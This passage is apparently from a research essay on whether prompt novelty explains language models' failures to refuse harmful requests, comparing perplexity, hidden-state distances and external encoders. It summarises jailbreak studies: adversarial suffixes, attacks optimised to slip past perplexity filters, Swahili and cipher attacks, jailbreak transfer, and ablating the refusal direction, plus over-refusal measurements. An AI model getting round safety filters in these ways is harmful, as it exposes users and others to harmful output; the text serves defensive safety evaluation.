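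However, a nearest-prompt score might not have helped here. The harder prompts were derived from in-distribution ones, and a longer version of a familiar prompt probably has an embedding close to the original's. The prompts are harder because of the number of steps, which an embedding trained to capture meaning does not necessarily represent.

The encoder was also not clearly wrong. All six methods lost at least 12 points of factuality on AlpacaEval, which did differ by the encoder's measure, but lost little or gained on the harder set. However, for five of the six methods, answers to the harder set were rated concise less often, by 5.5 to 17.8 points, so the models' behavior did change in a way that the similarity did not reflect.

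Janiak and colleagues computed these similarities only for general instructions, not for their safety prompts. They say clearly out-of-distribution safety sets are hard to find because safety datasets are meant to cover every domain where harm could occur.

### How much depends on the encoder

Ma and colleagues warn that their diversity scores rely on one encoder and clustering method, and that others "could shift rankings" among the 23 models they studied. They did not try another encoder, but they did measure diversity by word sequences, embeddings and topics. The pairwise correlations between these measures were only 0.47 to 0.51, so a model's rank already depends a good deal on how diversity is measured.

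In Kadadekar's results, the AUROC of the difference of averages ranged from 0.668 to 0.738 across encoders on the same responses. The differences in raw cosine similarity matter more for thresholds. On this dataset, the similarity of the safe and unsafe averages was about 0.965 with the two sentence encoders and over 0.997 with the two Qwen models, so a threshold of 0.97 would separate the averages with the sentence encoders but merge them with the Qwen models. A tester should set the threshold separately for each encoder, using held-back reference prompts, and trust a ranking more if two or three encoders agree on it.

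The Qwen rows also show that whether an embedding is external depends on the model under test. Averaged hidden states from Qwen2.5-3B are external when testing Gemma but not when testing Qwen2.5-3B itself.

### Perplexity from another model

Perplexity can also be computed with an external model. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) uses GPT-2 to score every prompt, whichever chat model the prompt was meant for. Each prompt gets one score, which doesn't depend on the chat model's tokenizer. The reference distribution is GPT-2's training data, which is mostly English web pages.

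Alon and Kamfonas were looking for adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that an optimization program appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. Of the 1,407 prompts they generated, nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the usable ones were above 200. The unusable ones still had the program's starting suffix of 20 exclamation marks and scored below 18, another example of repetitive text having low perplexity. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), a later defence against the same attack, describes adversarial suffixes as highly out-of-distribution under a reference model.

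On other prompts, the score both missed attacks and raised false alarms. The 79 adversarial prompts written by people had perplexities like those of normal text. Some harmless prompts, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages, scored ten times as high as the machine-made attacks. To reduce the false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, since the machine-made attacks were long and the strangest harmless prompts were short. On test data it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. Adding length improved suffix detection but made the result a worse measure of novelty, because the classifier learned to let short, strange prompts through.

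Scoring prompts with the evaluated model itself doesn't remove these problems. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a "self-perplexity" filter, with the threshold set at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench. It caught every prompt from the standard attack program but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts on average. When the researchers made the attack also optimize for low perplexity, the prompts almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, though less reliably past one that checked windows of ten tokens. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that fluent attacks can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts, so they look instead for a sustained rise in the uncertainty of next-token predictions. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini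 Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers note that no single threshold or window size may suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

Attacks written in other languages or in codes are the cases closest to the running prompts. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied Alon and Kamfonas's filter to three chat models in *SafeAligner* and had GPT-4 rate the safety of the replies from 1 (very unsafe) to 5. For Qwen1.5-7B, the score on multilingual attacks was 1.00 with and without the filter, and the score on ciphers fell from 1.44 without it to 1.24 with it. For Llama-3-8B, the cipher score rose from 2.98 to 4.92. A filter with one outside model and one threshold would block the same prompts for every chat model, so the attack prompts or the filter's settings probably differed between the two. The results are therefore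 weak evidence about outside filters, and they give no reason to expect one to catch harmful requests in other languages.

GPT-2 would probably give the Swahili request and the stew question much higher perplexities than Gemma would, since it was trained on far less Swahili. These scores reflect GPT-2's training data, so they don't measure how familiar Swahili is to Gemma. They are a fair measure of distance from English web text, which might be useful to a tester whose reference set is English safety prompts.

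### Can one model's geometry stand in for another's?

An external embedding model's distances are useful to the extent that it and the language model agree on which prompts are alike. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this kind of agreement among 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and took the last token's hidden state about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest hidden states.

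The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure uses only the lists, so it works even when the models' vectors have different lengths.

They then measured transfer, meaning how well an adversarial prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against another. Pairs of models with very similar neighbour lists always had strong transfer. Some pairs with dissimilar lists did too, so low similarity doesn't rule out shared weaknesses. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and adversarial prompts transferred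 better, which suggests that similarity itself affects transfer.

This gives some support to measuring novelty in a substitute model. Someone testing a closed model could compute Mahalanobis distances in an open one, and the result should be informative if the two models have similar neighbour lists. Checking that similarity requires the closed model's hidden states, which the tester doesn't have. The tester can check through the public interface whether adversarial prompts transfer, but good transfer doesn't establish that the geometry is similar, because dissimilar models also share weaknesses.

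The support is weaker for a sentence encoder, because Angell and colleagues compared chat models only with one another. A chat model's last-token vector helps it predict the start of a reply, while an encoder's vector is meant for matching texts by meaning. A tester with access to the evaluated model's weights can measure how much its neighbour lists overlap with the encoder's. It would make sense to do this on the prompts under test, since two models with similar neighbour lists for ordinary instructions may have different ones for Swahili or coded text.

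### The running prompts under all four scores

The external distance for the Swahili request depends heavily on the encoder. Developers train multilingual encoders to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so one that covers Swahili would score the request almost the same as the plain English version. The tester would then count the request as familiar, even for a model that rarely refuses in Swahili. An English-only encoder would place it far from the reference prompts, as it would nearly any Swahili text. Using both encoders would let the tester separate novelty of language from novelty of subject.

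The table compares the scores. Both distances use English safety prompts as the reference set. "Measured" means that a study applied the score to that kind of text, though no study used these exact prompts. "Reasoned" means that the entry is an expectation. Chua and colleagues measured a strong refusal signal for ordinary harmful requests, and Aziz and colleagues found weaker projections in poorly represented languages such as Swahili. The measured entries for the stew question are based on the false alarms that Feng and colleagues got on harmless Swahili conversations.

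| Prompt | Perplexity under the evaluated model | Mahalanobis distance | Refusal projection | External distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Low (reasoned) | Small (reasoned) | Strong (measured) | Small (reasoned) |
| Swahili request | Moderately high (reasoned) | Large (reasoned) | Weaker than in English (measured) | Small with a multilingual encoder, large with an English one (reasoned) |
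| Coded request | Very high (reasoned) | Large (reasoned) | Weak if the model can't decode it (reasoned) | Probably large, unless truncation removes it (reasoned) |
| Stew question | Moderately high (measured) | Large (measured) | Weak (reasoned) | Large with either encoder (reasoned) |

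## Whether the model's own scores are independent evidence

Perplexity, Mahalanobis distance and the refusal projection are computed from the same model that fails to refuse, so these scores may correlate with the failures for reasons unrelated to novelty. If the prompts a model fails to refuse have unusual scores, that alone doesn't show that the model fails because the prompts are new to it. Distances from an external encoder could be evidence for this explanation, because the encoder shares no activations with the model.

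### The circularity argument

1. A model computes its reply from the hidden states it has when the prompt ends, so those states largely determine whether it refuses.
2. The tester computes the novelty score from the same hidden states.
3. Two numbers computed from the same states can correlate because both depend on one feature of those states, whatever produced that feature.
4. A correlation between score and failure may therefore only restate that the model failed, without showing that novelty is the reason.

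How much this matters depends on how much of the score comes from the part of the hidden states that controls refusal.

The refusal projection's ability to predict refusals is weak evidence about novelty, because the projection itself helps determine whether a model refuses. If a model refused exactly when the projection exceeded 5, the projection would separate failures from refusals with an AUROC of 1, whether the failures came from an unfamiliar language, a persona or later fine-tuning. Real models don't follow so exact a rule, but Aziz and colleagues found something fairly close when they removed the refusal direction from the hidden states. At middle layers, this reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. A low projection on the prompts a model answers is therefore hardly surprising, and it is little help in explaining why the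 projection was low. Their finding that projections shift downward in rarer languages is more informative, because they ranked the languages by web data and not by anything inside the models.

Squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) adds up squared deviations in every direction, of which the refusal direction is only one. With 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary prompt's D² typically varies by about 90 around its average, and a refusal component 5 standard deviations from the reference mean adds only 25. But if the model refuses every reference prompt, the refusal component may hardly vary within the reference set. A prompt the model answers could then be 20 standard deviations from the mean in that direction, which would add 400 to D², enough to make the prompt look novel just because the model answers it.

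Perplexity is the least circular of the three because it is computed from predictions the model makes while reading the prompt, not from the final hidden state, from which the model begins its reply. A correlation can still mislead, since a model with poor Swahili may assign a Swahili prompt high perplexity and also reply incoherently. This is an ordinary confounder, which a tester can deal with by comparing prompts in the same language.

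### The case for looking inside the model

The opposing argument is that generalization depends on what is new to the model, and that no outside measure can detect this. A person may think a test is novel when it is familiar to the model.

Materials science provides good evidence for this. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by leaving a group of materials out of training, such as every compound containing a certain element. Models then predicted properties of the missing group, mainly formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements). Most tests were easy. When the missing group was every compound containing one element, a neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) in 85% of the tests on one database.

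To find out why, they mapped the vectors that the trained models assigned to each material. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in regions that the training materials covered well. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside those regions, and predictions for them were almost useless. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% lay inside the covered regions, although other researchers had cited success on them as a sign of emergent ability. More training data usually helped on tests inside the covered regions, but often helped little or did harm on tests outside them.

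Circularity is less of a problem in the materials study than in safety testing, because a prediction fails by differing from a reference value computed outside the model, whereas a refusal failure is the model's own behaviour. The study also weakens the claim that outside measures can't show what is novel to a model. For a method based on decision trees, it used descriptors that people had designed before any training. Those descriptors placed 93% of the compounds in one seemingly difficult test inside the covered region, and the model did well on that test.

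Letting the model define novelty can also bias a test of generalization. Suppose neither of two models had Swahili safety data. One gives the Swahili request nearly the same hidden state as the plain request and refuses it. The other gives it a distant hidden state and answers. Judged by hidden-state distance, the request is novel only to the model that failed, yet the first model generalized by treating the two prompts alike. A tester who dropped prompts whose hidden states were close to those of plain requests would remove the successes and keep the failures. Hidden-state distance may help explain why a model failed, but it is a bad rule for deciding which prompts test generalization.

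Researchers disagree about how well distances between representations predict safety failures. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that high similarity between a model's original safety data and the data later used to fine-tune it weakens the model's safeguards, even if the later data is harmless. This design is less circular, because the tester can measure similarity before fine-tuning changes the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues from earlier results that the loss of safety depends on the task, not on similarity. Both papers concern training data, so neither shows how a fixed model handles a new prompt.

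### When an unfamiliar prompt looks familiar

A model's hidden states can be used to detect prompts that are new to it only if those prompts produce unusual states. Training can prevent this by removing distinctions that don't matter for the task, as Feng and colleagues suggested of their guard model. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) uses the term feature collapse for cases where an unfamiliar input ends up with almost the same hidden state as a familiar one. Mahalanobis distance often works, so *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) is too strong as a general rule when it says that feature collapse makes detection from high-level representations impossible.

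In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews. At each stage, they tested whether a simple classifier could use the hidden states to predict a sentence's length and detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on both tests fell during fine-tuning, as did the AUROC for detecting reviews from another source. Across four pairs of datasets from different sources, the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.933 to 0.723, a drop like the one in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*.

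Safety fine-tuning may have a similar effect. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied it with an artificial language so they could control exactly what the model had seen. Each input combined a task, such as "design", with something to perform it on. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, just as designing a bicycle is fine but designing a bomb isn't. They trained small models to follow the instructions, then to give a fixed null output for unsafe ones. To imitate a request in an unfamiliar language, they used task words that weren't in the safety data but specified the same tasks as words that were.

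Safety training mostly made small changes to weights that acted on unsafe inputs, and the hidden states of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Adversarial inputs had hidden states closer to the safe cluster, so the model processed them as if they were safe. Jain and colleagues ran similar experiments on Llama models where they could. If the same is true of the Swahili request, it might score as familiar on a Mahalanobis distance when the reference set includes harmless prompts. However, a Swahili prompt could be closer to the safe cluster than to the unsafe one and still be far from both.

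### A worked case: refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a March 2026 study of over-refusal by Xue, Qi and colleagues, includes both a measurement from inside the model and a manipulation from outside it. They started from the idea that safety training teaches a model to refuse in response to harmless features that happen to occur in harmful requests. If the training data pairs a request for help making a fake testimonial video with a refusal, the model may also learn to associate "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing.

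To extract these cues, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep the harmless parts. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

To measure similarity inside the model, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful requests and refusals with P-SFT, which trains the model to refuse even after its reply has begun to agree. They then ran ordinary queries from the public Koala collection through the model and compared their last-token hidden states with those of the cues. The similarity score was the cosine averaged over layers from the 15th onward. Whether they averaged over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest cues, the queries the model refused were more similar to the cues than those it answered.

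Xue and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the cues cause over-refusal, but the evidence is open to the circularity objection. The fine-tuned model refused 94.73% of the cues, so similarity to the cues was mostly similarity to prompts that this model refuses. They also measured similarity at the last token and in later layers, where the tendency to refuse probably has a strong effect on the hidden state. If the model had refused a query for an unrelated reason, the query's hidden state might still have moved towards those of the cues.

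The outside manipulation avoids this problem. GPT-4o rewrote each cue in three steps. In step 1, it could change the wording but had to keep every entity, event and action. It could drop one of them in step 2 and any number in step 3. By step 3, the filing cabinet request had become a request to discuss how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". The researchers then measured how often models refused each version. They used P-SFT on Llama 2 and ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse less. α is the weight of the harmful examples in training. At α = 1, the model trains only on harmful examples, and at α = 0.2, harmless examples get most of the weight.

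| Prompts | SFT, before | SFT, α = 1 | SFT, α = 0.2 | P-SFT, before | P-SFT, α = 1 | P-SFT, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cues | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% | 22.18% | 94.73% | 66.94% |
| Step 1 | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% | 16.63% | 94.35% | 66.13% |
| Step 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% | 14.86% | 91.97% | 62.25% |
| Step 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% | 3.21% | 61.85% | 31.73% |

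The model refused less often as the prompts were rewritten further from the cues, a result that can be seen without reading its hidden states. With SFT and α = 0.2, the refusal rate fell from 71.37% to 45.38%. Before training, this model refused almost none of the prompts in any version, so the difference must come mainly from the new training.

The fall from 94.73% to 61.85% with P-SFT and α = 1 is harder to interpret, because Llama 2 already refused the original cues more often than the step 3 versions. Rewriting to step 3 lowered the odds of refusal (refusals per answered prompt) by a factor of about 8.6 before the new training and about 11 after it. On that scale, most of the gap was there from the start. Perhaps Llama 2's earlier safety training had used similar requests, or perhaps the step 3 prompts sound more innocent.

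The steps are a rough measure of distance, because Xue and colleagues defined them by instructions to GPT-4o and don't report an embedding distance for each one. Dropping details also makes a prompt shorter and vaguer, and either change could affect refusals.

They also varied the distance in the training data. They ran SFT on the modified Llama 3 again, using the cues or their rewritten versions as the harmless examples it should answer. The model refused 21.11% of Koala queries after training with the original cues, 54.56% with the step 2 versions, and 60.34% with the step 3 versions. The test queries were the same each time, so their wording can't explain the increase. The result suggests that harmless examples prevent over-refusal best when they closely resemble the harmful ones.

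### Remedies and what they cost

One could check the hidden-state measurement by recomputing the similarities with the Llama 2 checkpoint from before P-SFT. If the refused Koala queries were still closer to the cues in that checkpoint, P-SFT could not have created the pattern by changing the hidden states. That checkpoint had already had some safety training, so the original pretrained model would be a better choice. This check requires access to the earlier weights, and an earlier model can't reflect what later safety training taught the model to treat as new.

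Using a pretrained model may also reduce accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, pretrained models were worse at detecting new topics within one dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.742 against 0.885 after fine-tuning. The pretrained model also did worse in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, but that may not be a real disadvantage, since the guard's extra recall may have come from its judgment of harm. Chen and colleagues combined the distances from both checkpoints and did better on average than any earlier method they tried, but the circularity objection still applies to the part from the fine-tuned model.

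Another source of circularity is the tester's own choices. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, defines circular analysis as selecting features of the data in hindsight in a way that bears on the outcome. Picking the layer where a score best separates failures from refusals is an example. Suppose a tester has 50 failures and 50 refusals, and tries 32 layers and five token positions, which makes 160 readings. Even if every reading were pure noise, independent of the others, the best one would have an AUROC of about 0.65 on those prompts. (Readings from neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect would be smaller.)

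The tester can avoid this by fixing the layer, token position and reference set before looking at any failures. Xue and colleagues partly did so by averaging over a range of layers and reporting results for four different numbers of neighbours. Adding 20 Swahili samples showed that the reference set can matter as much as the layer. A choice made in advance may be a poor one, however. Tuning on other known failures is reasonable if the tester keeps them out of the final test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that researchers using a benchmark of questions about images often chose their models on the OOD test set itself, which defeats the purpose of the test.

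Length and language need controls because either can produce a correlation on its own. The long film reviews in Chen and colleagues' tests averaged 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so a detector could separate them by length alone. For language, suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 30 of 100 in Swahili, and a novelty score rates every Swahili prompt above every English one but is random within each language. The score's AUROC for predicting failures to refuse is 0.81 over all 200 prompts but 0.5 within each language, so it predicts failures no better than a label for the prompt's language would.

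But if the tester wants to know whether the model fails because Swahili is new to it, controlling for language by comparing Swahili prompts only with one another removes the difference in question. It makes more sense to match the prompts on length and report results both across languages and within each one. This requires more prompts, because each language group contains only some of them.

Harmless novel prompts help distinguish a novelty score from a measure of refusal. The table shows the ideal scores for a model that answers the Swahili request.

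| Prompt | Novelty | Harm | Tendency to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Low | High | High |
| Stew question, in English | Low | Low | Low |
| Swahili request | High | High | Low |
| Stew question, in Swahili | High | Low | Low |

If the tester uses only the two harmful prompts, novelty is just the reverse of the tendency to refuse, and no analysis can tell them apart. The English stew question separates them because both scores should be low for it. The Swahili stew question separates novelty from harm. A score that stays low on harmless Swahili is probably measuring something other than distance from English safety data, even if it predicts failures well. Adding the stew questions takes little work, but someone has to check the translations, and harmless prompts can't show whether the model refuses harmful ones.

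Manipulating distance directly gives the best evidence that novelty causes failures. A tester could write several versions of one harmful request, each further from the reference set, while keeping the length and the harm fixed. Two external encoders could check that the distance increased at each step. If refusals fell step by step, the tester could then check whether the model's own scores changed too. Keeping everything else fixed is hard, as the shorter and vaguer step 3 prompts show. A rewrite can also remove the harm along with the familiar wording, and answering a harmless request isn't a failure.

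The tester can instead leave the prompts alone and change the training data, as Xue and colleagues did with their harmless examples. The tester could train one copy of a model with Swahili refusals and another without them, then give both the same Swahili request. Comparing the responses would show how much the request's absence from training matters. This requires access to the weights and more computing. The result applies to those copies, and a commercial model trained on a different mixture of safety data might behave differently.
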